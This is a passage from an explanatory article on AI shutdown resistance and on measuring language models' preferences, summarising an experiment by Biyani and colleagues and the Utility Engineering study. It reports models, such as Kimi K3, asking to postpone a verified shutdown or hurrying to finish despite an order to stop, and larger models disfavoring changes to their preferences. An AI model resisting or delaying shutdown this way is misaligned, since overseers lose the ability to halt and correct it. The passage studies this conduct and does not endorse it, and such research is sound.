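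In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid, so doubt about the source doesn't explain every case. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then asked to postpone it because it had finished a fix but hadn't submitted it. This looks like a small instrumental gain outweighing an order, since one more step would have completed the job.

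If that were the general rule, a request that removed the gain should remove the resistance. Some evidence supports this. In all three settings, models were least likely to resist when the request said that the team had canceled the task and wouldn't use the work. But other differences are harder to explain by the stakes. In the developers' sessions, models resisted a plain "stop now, please" 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a message that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. The second message might seem more urgent. Kimi K3 sometimes took a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget, which limits how much text it can process, as a reason to hurry up and finish, even though the warning ended with an order to stop.

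Biyani and colleagues, who include Thornley, point out that an agent could score perfectly by preventing anyone from asking it to stop. Their experiment begins when the request arrives, so it doesn't test whether a model would hide the shutdown button beforehand. It also tests only goals given in the prompt. A model that acquired its own goal in training might resist shutdown more.

### How often models choose what they prefer

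All these tests rely on guesses about what a model values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure those values in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options reversed, because a model may favor whichever comes first.

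They then looked for a set of utilities that would account for the answers. Their method treats each outcome's utility as a quantity that varies around an average, so a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Let *d* be the average utility of outcome *x* minus that of outcome *y*, and let *s*² be the sum of their variances. The probability that the model prefers *x* is then

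$$\Pr(\text{prefers } x) = \Phi(d/s)$$

Here Φ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one-half when the averages are the same.

Under this formula, the size of a gain strongly affects how often the model prefers it. In the server example, the average utilities are 0.9006 for getting the server and 0.9000 for doing the task directly. If each varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, the model would prefer the server only 51.7% of the time. If the margin were 0.03 instead of 0.0006, it would prefer the server 98.3% of the time. A strict maximizer would choose the server every time in both cases.

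The fit improved as models became larger. The largest models gave circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveler, in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected-utility theory requires. In 20 small scenarios where one state could lead to another, larger models tended to value the earlier states instrumentally, according to where they led. Larger models were also less favorable to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

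Stating a preference between two sentences is different from acting on it, so the researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far more often than chance would produce with many paintings to choose from, but a strict maximizer with correctly measured utilities would do it every time. The score doesn't show how much less the model valued the options it named in the remaining cases. If most of those cases involved paintings that the model valued almost equally, it could be a maximizer with slightly noisy estimates. If it often passed over a painting that it valued much more, something other than those utilities must have determined its answer, perhaps what people usually write about famous paintings.
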